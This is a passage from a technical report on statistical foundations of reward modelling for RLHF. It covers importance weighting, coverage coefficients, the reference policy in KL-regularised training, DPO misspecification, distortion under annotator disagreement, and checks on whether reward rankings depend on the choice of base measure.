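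$$R\;\le\;\hat R_w+\frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,(1+\chi^2)\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For a finite class of models $\mathcal{H}$, the bound replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)$. The main term contains the effective sample size, $n/(1+\chi^2)$. In the length example with 1,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the shift raises the margin of error from 0.08 to 0.12. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that multiplies everything by the largest weight, so the bound here is tighter when large weights are rare.

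Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that a better analysis cannot remove the dependence on $\chi^2$. If the weights are bounded, $n$ is large enough and the class contains a model that is always wrong, there is a small but fixed chance that some model's weighted loss differs from its true loss by at least $\sqrt{\chi^2/(4n)}$.

The weights often have no upper limit. Cortes and colleagues still obtain a guarantee in that case if $\chi^2$ is finite, but the margin of error shrinks as $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the margin then takes more than six times as much data, instead of four times as much.

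Even the requirement that $\chi^2$ be finite is easy to violate. For two normal distributions, $\chi^2$ is infinite once the data's standard deviation is less than about 71% of the target's. In a two-dimensional experiment, Cortes and colleagues drew training points from distributions with 75% and 30% of the target's standard deviation. Learning succeeded fairly quickly at 75%, but at 30% the error was still close to 50%, the level of guessing, after 5,000 points. This happened because an occasional point far from the centre received an enormous weight and effectively determined the classifier. The analogous case for a reward model is a policy that has become more varied than the one that wrote the data.

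### Trading variance for bias

Most remedies shrink the large weights, and every one of them gives up some of the correction. With 1,000 comparisons from the length example, reweighted toward a target of 25% short and 75% long pairs, the trade looks like this:

| Weights (short, long) | Effective sample size | Fitted slope | Divergence on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: 1, 1 | 1,000 | +0.40 | 0.56 |
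| Flattened, power 0.5: 0.58, 1.73 | 750 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Mixture denominator, $\alpha=0.5$: 0.5, 1.5 | 750 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Clipped at 2: 0.33, 2 | 519 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Full: 0.33, 3 | 429 | −0.40 | 0.25 |

The last column is the average divergence with unlimited data, so it shows bias alone. Clipping, which lowers every weight above a limit to that limit, recovers nearly all of the correction here and keeps 21% more effective data than full weighting. This result is partly luck, because the largest weight was only 3. When the target consists mostly of rare pairs, a limit low enough to stabilise the fit removes most of the correction. Cortes and colleagues also warn that clipping may not improve performance.

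A mixture denominator has no such bias if the developer really collects the data from that mixture. Suppose a tenth of the labelled pairs come from the current policy and the rest from the old one. With the mixture's density in the denominator, neither the weights nor $1+\chi^2$ can exceed 10. The limiting effective sample size is then at least the number of pairs from the current policy, even if the old data add little information.

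Another remedy is to compute the weights on fewer features. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features can never raise the limiting effective share. Suppose the ten flight answers were equally likely, and a new policy still recommends a refund 90% of the time but now uses one refund phrasing 82% of the time and each of the other eight 1% of the time. Weighting by exact string reduces 1,000 comparisons to the equivalent of about 21. Weighting by meaning keeps the full 1,000, because the recommendations haven't changed and so every weight equals 1.

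Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, learn such a coarser description from the labelled data and estimate the density ratio over its features. Their error bounds depend on the number of these latent features, not the number of original ones. For a moderately smooth target function (a smoothness index of 2), halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data with 5 features and $2^{52}$ times as much with 100.

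In experiments on six datasets, combining learned features with latent weights gave the highest average accuracy of four variants. The theory covers binary classification and requires the description to retain everything that affects the label. If it doesn't, the fit can be biased no matter how large the effective sample size is.

Doubly robust estimators leave the large weights alone but apply them to smaller numbers. A developer trains an auxiliary preference model, which gives a predicted loss $m(z)$ for every pair, and estimates the target loss as

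$$\mathbb{E}_{C'}\big[m(z)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{C}\big[w(z)\,\big(\ell(z)-m(z)\big)\big].$$

The first average needs only unlabelled responses from the current policy. The second average removes the auxiliary model's errors if the weights are right, and it is zero whatever the weights are if the auxiliary model is right. But where the old data contain no comparisons, the estimate depends entirely on the auxiliary model's extrapolation.

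Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use the correction without a shift, where every weight is 1 and the target is the reference policy that wrote the data. They prove that this correction lowers the variance of the fitted reward when the reward model is misspecified, and makes no difference in large samples when the model is correct. It lowers variance by removing the randomness in which pairs were sampled. That randomness affects the fit only if the expected gradient, averaged over possible preference labels, differs between pairs, and at the best fit of a correct model it is zero for every pair.

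In the original 75/25 length data, a perfect auxiliary model would halve the variance of the slope, as would doubling the number of labels. On the HH-RLHF data, judges preferred the resulting policy's responses to those of nine baselines 53% to 98% of the time. The method doesn't reduce bias toward the old policy, because it still targets the distribution that the old policy produced.

### When training ignores the weights

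All of this assumes that the weights influence the fitted network, but Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that this influence may disappear as training continues. They trained networks on 10,000 small images to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights clearly affected the predictions early on, but after 1,000 passes over the data, the share of images classified as dogs was no longer clearly related to the weights. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks with the same weights and different random seeds (78%). However, the first figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some noise. A language model fine-tuned to detect paraphrases behaved the same way.

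This follows from the logistic loss. If a network can fit every label, the loss on a pair with weight $w$ shrinks roughly as $w\,e^{-t}$ as its score gap $t$ grows. A pair with nine times the weight of another therefore ends up with a gap only $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ larger. That difference is large early in training, but it hardly matters if training continues until all the gaps are 30 or more.

In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, both restored some of the effect of the importance weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found this awkward because the strength of the correction depends on the regularisation setting as well as on the importance weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset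 Shift* (2025), a smaller study, obtained the same pattern on the same image collection.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that when a linear model can separate the data perfectly, the direction of its parameters converges to the same solution whatever the importance weights are. The weights affect only the speed of convergence. When the data contain a part that no parameters can separate, the weights still determine the solution on that part.

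Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that importance weighting loses its effect because of the loss function, not the size of the network. They replace the exponential tail of the logistic loss with one that falls as a power of the score gap, such as $w/t$ for a pair with weight $w$ and gap $t$. If one pair has nine times the weight of another, its gap then tends towards three times the other's, and this ratio persists however long training continues. Test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with reweighted cross-entropy. The drawback for a reward model is that score gaps fitted with such a loss are no longer the log odds of an annotator's choice.

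Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, so applying their result to preference pairs is an inference. With one label per pair and billions of parameters, a network can probably fit every recorded choice, and the effect of importance weights fades in that case. But teams often stop after about one pass over the data, as Ouyang and colleagues did to avoid overfitting, and at that stage the weights still have an effect. They also matter when repeated labels for a pair conflict, since no score can fit both labels. A developer can test whether the weights matter by training twice with very different weights and checking whether the scores on held-out pairs differ by more than they do between random seeds.

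### Coverage when nobody reweights

A developer who never reweights doesn't escape the overlap problem. A policy trained against a fixed reward model still meets that model's errors at the frequencies of its own responses. Let $e(x,y)$ be the learned reward minus the true one, and $w$ the density ratio between the new policy's responses and the ones in the reward model's training data. The importance-weighting identity and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

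$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e]\big|=\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,e]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e^2]}.$$

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses this as the reward-shift part of a larger bound and calls $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ the coverage coefficient. Its square, $1+\chi^2$, is the number that determines the effective sample size. The paper also shows that the coefficient is at most the product of a factor for changed prompts and a factor for changed responses.

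Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the typical error on the old data is 0.05. When the flight policy moves from 90% refunds to 10%, the coefficient is 2.85, so the average error on the new responses is at most 0.14. At a drift of 10 nats, the coefficient is at least $e^5\approx148$ and the bound exceeds 7, which is uninformative because rewards can't exceed 1. The actual error may still be small if the reward model generalises well. The typical error is also hard to measure, because comparisons don't show the true reward.

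Pessimistic methods handle poor coverage by discounting high scores that rest on little data. Suppose one response won its only comparison and another won 800 out of 1,000 against the same opponent. The estimate that best fits the data ranks the first response higher. A cautious developer could instead compare the lowest win rates still plausible at the 95% level, 5% for the first and 78% for the second, and choose the second.

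Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a policy trained on an ordinary reward model can fail even though the model's fit converges on the data, while a policy trained on a pessimistic version comes close to the best policy that the data cover. They regard the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy as a form of pessimism. Pessimism guards against having too few comparisons, but it does not correct a compromise that a misspecified model would reach with any amount of data.

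How much coverage a method needs also depends on whether it samples from the policy it is training. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares Direct Preference Optimization with reinforcement learning that samples responses during training. Suppose a reference policy writes responses A and B about equally often and C once in a million times, and the data compare only A with B. The loss in Direct Preference Optimization depends only on how the policy's ratio of A to B has changed, so a policy that moves 90% of its probability to C and divides the rest equally between A and B has the same loss as the reference policy. Reinforcement learning would sample C and penalize the policy for a KL divergence of about 12 nats from the reference.

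Song and colleagues prove that Direct Preference Optimization needs global coverage, which limits the maximum density ratio for every possible policy. Penalised reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, which limits that ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

Global coverage isn't achievable for text, because its limit on the density ratio can't be smaller than the number of possible responses, which is about $10^{470}$ for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Local coverage is a weaker requirement but still demanding, since a drift of 2 nats is enough to move 18% of the probability to C, where the density ratio is then 180,000.

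Chi-squared preference optimisation, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) propose in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, strongly penalises such moves without sampling. Let $\rho=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) treats $\beta\log\rho$ as the reward, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The new method uses $\beta(\rho+\log\rho)$, which corresponds to penalising the chi-squared divergence as well as the KL divergence. Take a response whose reward is $10\beta$ higher than that of a response with $\rho=1$. Its $\rho$ is $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ under DPO and 8.8 under the new method. The policy therefore can't give high probability to a response that the data hardly contain. The drawback is that it also moves slowly towards a rare response that is excellent.

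These guarantees rest on different assumptions, listed below. All of them assume a single true reward, so none applies when annotators disagree in a way that no reward function can reproduce.

| Result | Coverage required | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-shift bound (Tang and colleagues) | Finite $\chi^2$ between the policy's responses and the reward model's training data | Small average squared error on the training responses; rewards between 0 and 1 |
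| Pessimistic fit (Zhu, Jiao and Jordan) | Comparisons that are informative about the responses of the policy to be matched | Bradley–Terry choices; reward linear in known features |
| Direct Preference Optimization (Song and colleagues) | Bounded density ratio for every policy | Accurate implied reward on the data's own responses |
| Penalised reinforcement learning (Song and colleagues) | Bounded density ratio for policies near the reference | Accurate reward model on the data's own responses |
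| Chi-squared preference optimisation (Huang and colleagues) | Finite $\chi^2$ between the policy to be matched and the reference | Bradley–Terry choices; bounded score gaps; a policy class that contains the best penalised policy |

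## The reference policy as a second base measure

Even with an accurate reward model, what the trained policy writes also depends on the reference policy, because standard training penalises the policy for moving away from it. The reward determines how much more or less likely each response is than under the reference policy, so the reference policy acts as a second base measure.

### The KL-regularised optimum

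For a single prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference policy, and $\beta$ is the price of each nat. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

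Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) bounds how far training can move the policy, using the fact that $\pi^*$ must do at least as well as the reference policy. The KL divergence is at most the gain in average reward divided by $\beta$, which is at most 10 nats when rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$.

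Dividing the optimal policy by the reference policy gives a density, $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy, whatever $\beta$ is.

Suppose the reference policy recommends a refund 90% of the time and rebooking 10% of the time. The trained policy recommends them equally often when $0.1\,e^{r_2/\beta}=0.9\,e^{r_1/\beta}$, so the reward for rebooking, $r_2$, must exceed the reward for a refund, $r_1$, by $\beta\ln 9$. The table expresses this gap as the share of annotators who would have to prefer rebooking under the Bradley–Terry model. The last column shows how often the trained policy recommends rebooking if 60% of annotators prefer it.

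| $\beta$ | Advantage needed to draw level | Annotators who must prefer rebooking | Rebooking after training, if 60% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 90% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 55% | 86% |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 51% | Over 99.9% |

No row comes close to 60%. The trained policy mostly follows the reference policy when the penalty is strong, and gives nearly all the probability to the majority's choice when it is weak.

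The formula also applies to groups of responses. If every phrasing of an answer has the same reward, only the answer's total reference probability matters, not how many phrasings share it. The reference policy therefore avoids the problem of counting strings, but it weights each meaning by how often an earlier model produced it.

### Two measures in one policy

The candidate distribution affects the learned reward, while the reference policy affects the policy optimized against that reward. When annotators disagree and scores are unrestricted, the learned reward orders responses by their Borda scores, which depend on the candidates. Halpern and colleagues point out that the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then gives the same order. They describe the Borda score as weighted by the reference policy, which is correct only if the candidates came from that policy.

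In the three-topic example, a developer could learn the reward from candidates split equally among the topics or from candidates of which half are about food, then train from a reference policy with either mix. The table gives the most common topic after training for each combination.

| Candidates | Reference policy | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Equal shares | Romance, 38% | Romance, 75% |
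| Equal shares | Half food | Food, 45% | Romance, 71% |
| Half food | Equal shares | Art, 39% | Art, 85% |
| Half food | Half food | Food, 45% | Art, 81% |

With the weaker penalty, the candidates determine which topic dominates. With the stronger one, food still dominates if the reference policy favours it, even though food has the lowest reward in every row. Developers should therefore focus more on the candidates if they plan to optimise hard, and more on the reference policy's outputs if they plan to stay close to it.

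Changing the reference policy is equivalent to changing the reward. Training with a reference $\nu$ gives the same optimum as keeping $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and adding $\beta\log(\nu(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ to each reward. If developers compare two reward models by training a policy against each from a different reference, this extra term also affects the comparison.

### The implicit reward in Direct Preference Optimization

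Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) runs the formula backwards. Any policy $\pi_\theta$ is the optimum for the reward

$$\hat r_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

up to the usual constant for each prompt. DPO puts this implicit reward into the logistic loss and adjusts the policy directly. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every response has an implicit reward of zero. A policy that gives a response twice its reference probability has an implicit reward of $0.69\beta$ for it, whether the response was common or rare to begin with.

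When each pair has a single label, the logistic loss doesn't limit the score gaps. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) reports that DPO's implicit rewards typically overfit and tend towards infinity, sometimes while the probability of the preferred responses falls to zero. Its method instead trains the policy to match the scores of a separate reward model, which gives the gaps a finite target.

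The backwards step assumes that the policy can represent every distribution over responses. No real language model can, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines this case. The policy's architecture and the reference restrict which implicit rewards are available. If the true reward is not among them, DPO fits a compromise that weights each pair by its count, as an ordinary misspecified reward model does.

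The example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy is uniform. The trained policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The implicit rewards are therefore $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, so the policy can't raise both A and B relative to C. Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the data are unlimited, and $\beta=1$.

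| Comparisons in the data | Fitted $\theta$ | Probability of B, the best response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 2.00 |
| Nearly all A v C | +1.00 | 9% | 1.85 |
| Equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 48% | 2.17 |
| Nearly all A v B | −0.50 | 51% | 2.20 |
| Nearly all B v C | −2.00 | 87% | 2.75 |

When nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, the fit raises A to match that pair and has to lower B. Training then makes the policy worse than the reference. If the other two pairs are equally common, this begins once comparisons between A and C make up about 65% of the data. Good coverage doesn't prevent the problem, since the reference policy already gives each response a third of the probability.

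Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with training a separate reward model first, which cannot lower the average true reward if the reward model is accurate. But a separate reward model that is too simple depends on pair frequencies in the same way. The advantage of a separate model is that it can be chosen from a richer class than the policy's implicit rewards.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable term to each response's implicit reward. A penalty restricts these terms to changes that don't alter the best policy when the KL penalty is strong. In the example, this allows the method to add the same amount to A and B. Setting $\beta\theta=-0.5$ and adding 1.5 to both gives implicit rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The gaps between these rewards all match the true gaps, so the fit no longer depends on how often each pair occurs.

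The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Both methods used the same comparisons, so AuxDPO's large improvement over DPO doesn't show how much pair frequencies alone had distorted the DPO policy.

### What a mismatch can cost

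When a team reuses a public dataset, its reference policy often writes quite differently from the models that wrote the dataset's responses. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang show how much harm this mismatch can do when users disagree.

In this setup, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A user picks $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y)-u(z)))$, where $\kappa$ sets how reliably choices follow utilities. A training method is judged by a ratio: the highest average utility of any policy within a given KL divergence of the reference, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can reach for any population of users, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

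This report writes $\kappa$ for what the distortion papers call $\beta$, because $\beta$ here already stands for the weight of the KL penalty. Halpern and colleagues write $\eta$ for $\kappa$ and $1/\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty in their survey and a strong one here.

Some distortion is unavoidable, because a comparison reveals little about how strongly a user feels. Suppose 9.2% of users give one response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while everyone else gives that response 0 and all others 0.04. With $\kappa=5$, every pair of responses splits the comparisons evenly, yet the first response has 2.5 times the average utility of the others. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can tell which response it is. The general limit is

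$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is 2.5 for $\kappa=5$ and 5.0 for $\kappa=10$. Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues proposed as a way to do without a scalar reward, achieves this limit for any candidate distribution and any reference policy. For RLHF without a KL limit, the worst case is at most the square of this expression, and for large $\kappa$ it is at least about $\kappa$.

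With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. The proof uses three responses, which we can picture as a full answer, a short answer and a joke. Let $\kappa=5$. For 97% of users, the full answer has a utility of 1, the short answer 0.2 and the joke 0. For the other 3%, the joke has a utility of 1 and the other two responses 0. Full answers make up 99% of the candidates, but the reference policy almost never writes one, and it writes short answers and jokes equally often.

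Users prefer the short answer to the joke 71% of the time, but nearly every comparison in the data is against a full answer. The joke beats the full answer 3.6% of the time, and the short answer beats it 3.2% of the time, so the learned reward is slightly higher for the joke. If the KL limit is $\ln 2$, the policy can switch entirely to jokes or entirely to short answers, but it can't switch to full answers. RLHF therefore produces jokes, with an average utility of 0.03, when short answers would give 0.19. With $\kappa=10$ and a population chosen to maximize the ratio between these two utilities, the same construction gives a ratio of about 640.

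The example depends on an extreme reference policy. The learned reward puts the joke only 0.05 above the short answer but the full answer 3.3 above the joke. If the reference policy wrote a full answer even once in a million times, training would use most of the allowed divergence to make full answers more likely, and jokes would gain little. If the candidates had come from the reference policy, most informative comparisons would have been between short answers and jokes, and the short answer would have scored higher than the joke.

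Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the two distributions match. A 2026 reanalysis by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, answers the question for a version of RLHF that clips the rewards. When the candidates come from the reference policy, distortion is at most a constant times $\kappa$, which is the best possible rate. Otherwise, in what they call a representative range of penalty strengths, it grows in proportion to

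$$\kappa B,$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the density ratio between the candidate distribution and the reference policy. They conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and is not a basic property of RLHF.

Because of the logarithm, $B$ grows much more slowly than coverage coefficients based on the density ratio itself. If the largest ratio rises from a thousand to a million, $B$ only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8. For distortion to grow exponentially in $\kappa$, $B$ would have to grow almost as fast, which requires a reference policy that assigns an extremely small probability to something common in the data. But $B$ can be large for exact strings. If one distribution makes each of a response's 200 tokens twice as likely as the other does, the log ratio is 139.

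These bounds are a reason to draw the compared responses from the policy that will serve as the reference. A team using someone else's comparisons can instead fit the reference to the dataset's winning responses, as Rafailov and colleagues do. The staged method of Ackermann and colleagues moves both distributions towards the latest policy. Independent sampling also matters, because Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF may have no limit for a given $\kappa$ if a developer chooses which pairs to compare.

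Matching the distributions has a drawback that distortion doesn't measure, because the benchmark includes only policies near the reference. In the example, a developer who switched to comparing short answers with jokes would get low distortion but learn almost nothing about full answers, which 97% of users like best. If the reference policy rarely produces good responses, the developer needs to improve it before matching the comparisons to it.

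Worst-case ratios are also a poor guide to typical losses. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured distortion with people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their own method, which can give each group a different mix of coffees. These losses were far from exponential, although four coffees are a much smaller set of options than the responses a language model can write.

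### Replacing the reference with entropy

Even when the comparisons are matched to the reference policy, the trained policy keeps the reference policy's tendencies. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) object that these tendencies come from an unaligned model and persist even with a perfect reward model. In the refund example, 60% of annotators preferred rebooking, but the trained policy recommended it 14% or 86% of the time, depending on $\beta$. Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases where training nearly eliminates a minority's choice.

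They want the policy to satisfy $\pi(y)\propto e^{r(y)}$, so that it chooses between two responses in the same proportion as the annotators do. To find a regulariser $R$ with this property, they maximise $\sum_y\pi(y)\,[r(y)+R(\pi(y))]$. At the optimum, $r+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)$ must be the same for every response. Substituting $r=\log\pi+\text{constant}$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big]=-\log\pi+\text{constant},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

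The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same total for every policy, so only $-\log\pi$ matters. Its average is the policy's entropy, so this term rewards varied output. This method, called preference matching, has no $\beta$ to tune. The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one.

Preference matching removes the reference policy but still depends on a base measure. Xiao and colleagues note that their objective is the usual KL-penalized one with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy. The uniform distribution gives every string the same weight, so the method matches preferences between strings rather than meanings. Suppose there are nine refund phrasings and one rebooking answer, and 60% of annotators prefer rebooking. A policy trained this way recommends rebooking 14% of the time. The KL penalty with $\beta=1$ gives the same result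 when the reference recommends a refund 90% of the time.

Uniform weight over strings also gives each nonsense string as much weight as a sensible one. If one token in a hundred is a sensible continuation at each step, only one in $10^{200}$ strings of 100 tokens makes sense throughout. Sensible strings would then need a reward about 460 higher than the rest to hold half the probability, and reward models fitted to human choices don't produce gaps of that size. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the model stopped writing natural text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, was 2,344.

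They therefore use a conditional version that applies the entropy term only to responses that resemble natural language. Someone still has to decide which responses qualify, and each qualifying string still counts equally. They measured the KL divergence between the trained policy and the distribution that the reward model implies. It was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 under standard RLHF, and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16. The method aims to reduce this divergence, so the result shows that the training works as intended but doesn't establish that users prefer the responses.

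Matching annotators' preferences is also the wrong aim for some prompts. If 10% of annotators pick an incorrect answer to a factual question, a matched policy would give that answer 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues limit the goal to prompts with no single correct answer.

For such prompts, a developer can give each meaning equal weight and still rely on the reference policy for fluent wording. Let $G(y)$ be the group of responses with the same meaning as $y$. Subtracting $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(G(y))$ from the reward has the same effect as using a reference policy that samples a meaning uniformly, then samples a response with that meaning from the original policy. In the refund example with $\beta=0.1$, this raises the reward for rebooking by 0.22 relative to a refund, which is exactly the advantage rebooking needed to become as likely as a refund. With $\beta=1$, the policy would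 then recommend rebooking 60% of the time, as the annotators do. The developer has to estimate each meaning's probability by sampling from the reference policy and grouping the responses.

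## Testing whether a result depends on the choice

The base measure for a reward model can reasonably give each meaning equal weight, weight responses by how often the current policy produces them, or follow the mix of responses in the comparison data as collected. A developer who can't decide between these can test whether the important responses keep the same order under every reasonable measure. If they do, the developer doesn't need to choose.

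### Five checks

1. Hold out whole generators instead of random pairs. Set aside every pair in which a particular model wrote either response, train on the rest, and test on the pairs set aside.
2. Refit the reward model under two or three defensible measures and change nothing else.
3. Add near-duplicates of one answer to the data and refit again.
4. Report the effective sample size of every weighted fit.
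5. Compare the responses that each fit ranks highest, as well as average accuracy.

Two fits that differ only in their random seeds also disagree to some extent. A developer should therefore repeat one fit with several seeds and treat only differences larger than those between seeds as failures.

| Check | What a failure looks like | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out generator | Accuracy far below that of a reward model trained on such pairs | Missing coverage, or a compromise that suits the other generators |
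| Other measures | The order of important responses changes | Disagreement among annotators, or a model class that is too simple |
| Near-duplicates | Paraphrases get different scores, or an unrelated response changes rank | The fit counts strings |
| Effective sample size | Thousands of comparisons are worth a few dozen | Too little overlap with the target |
| Highest-ranked responses | Average accuracy is the same but the top picks are worse | Errors among the highest scores |

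### Holding out a generator

A random tenth of the pairs, held out for testing, has the same mix of responses as the training pairs, so the test favours the same compromise. Suppose that in the length example one model wrote all the short pairs and another wrote all the long ones. With the 75/25 mix, the fitted slope of +0.40 agrees with 69% of annotators' choices on random held-out pairs, but with only 12% on the long pairs. If the developer instead holds out all of the second model's pairs before training, the test contains only long pairs and shows the 12% agreement.

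Low accuracy could also mean that annotators disagree more about the second model's responses. To find out, the developer can train another reward model on half of the held-out pairs and test both reward models on the other half. In the length example, the new reward model reaches 88%, so annotators' preferences on these pairs aren't hard to predict.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models that differed only in where their comparisons came from. Some prompts had pairs of responses from the policy the team planned to train, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The rest had pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from other models. An existing reward model labeled all the pairs.

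| Prompts with the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A team would choose the bottom row if it tested on UltraFeedback and the top row if it tested on its own policy's responses. The second row looks like a good compromise because it loses 0.4 points in one column and gains 10.2 in the other.

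Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They made ten reward models from the same comparisons by flipping different shares of the labels. They treated each in turn as the true reward and measured how well the accuracy of the others predicted the quality of the policies trained on them. With test responses from four different language models, the rank correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.70 for Best-of-N sampling and from 0.53 to 0.65 for PPO. Using test responses from the trained model itself didn't consistently improve the prediction.

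But these ten reward models differed only in label noise. All had trained on the same responses, so none was especially inaccurate on responses from a particular generator. The experiment therefore can't show that the generator is unimportant when reward models differ in coverage, as Razin and colleagues' reward models did.

### How close the three-topic example is to changing

When a developer knows how annotators split on every pair, a calculation can replace the refits. In the three-topic example, let food supply a share $f$ of the candidates while romance and art divide the rest equally. The Borda scores are

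$$B(\text{romance})=\tfrac{1-f}{2}(0.5+0.7)+0.4f=0.6-0.2f,$$

$$B(\text{art})=\tfrac{1-f}{2}(0.3+0.5)+0.7f=0.4+0.3f.$$

Food scores $0.45+0.05f$ and never leads. Romance and art tie at $f=0.40$. With equal shares, food descriptions make up 33% of the candidates, so raising their share by less than 7 percentage points is enough to change the leader.

This holds however romance and art divide the rest. The difference between their scores is always $0.2-0.5f$, which depends only on food's share, $f$. With three responses, the Borda order of any two depends only on the share of the third.

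| Order | Holds while |
|---|---|
| Romance above art | Food supplies less than 40% |
| Art above food | Romance supplies less than 40% |
| Romance above food | Art supplies more than 20% |

Chance alone can push food's share of the sample past 40%, the point at which art overtakes romance. Suppose a generator picks each topic a third of the time and a team samples 30 descriptions. The probability that 13 or more are about food is 17%, so about one such team in six would rank art above romance, even with perfectly accurate preference shares for every pair. Reporting that romance ranks first as long as food supplies less than 40% of the candidates is more useful than reporting only that romance ranks first.

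### Near-duplicates and small effective samples

For the third check, a developer can add paraphrases of one answer and give each the original's labels. This needs no new annotation, but it assumes that the original annotators weren't judging the wording. The refitted model should then meet Procaccia and colleagues' two conditions: the original and its paraphrases get nearly equal scores, and the other scores hardly change. In the three-topic example, extra food descriptions violate the second condition by moving art above romance, which a developer who looks only at the food scores would miss.

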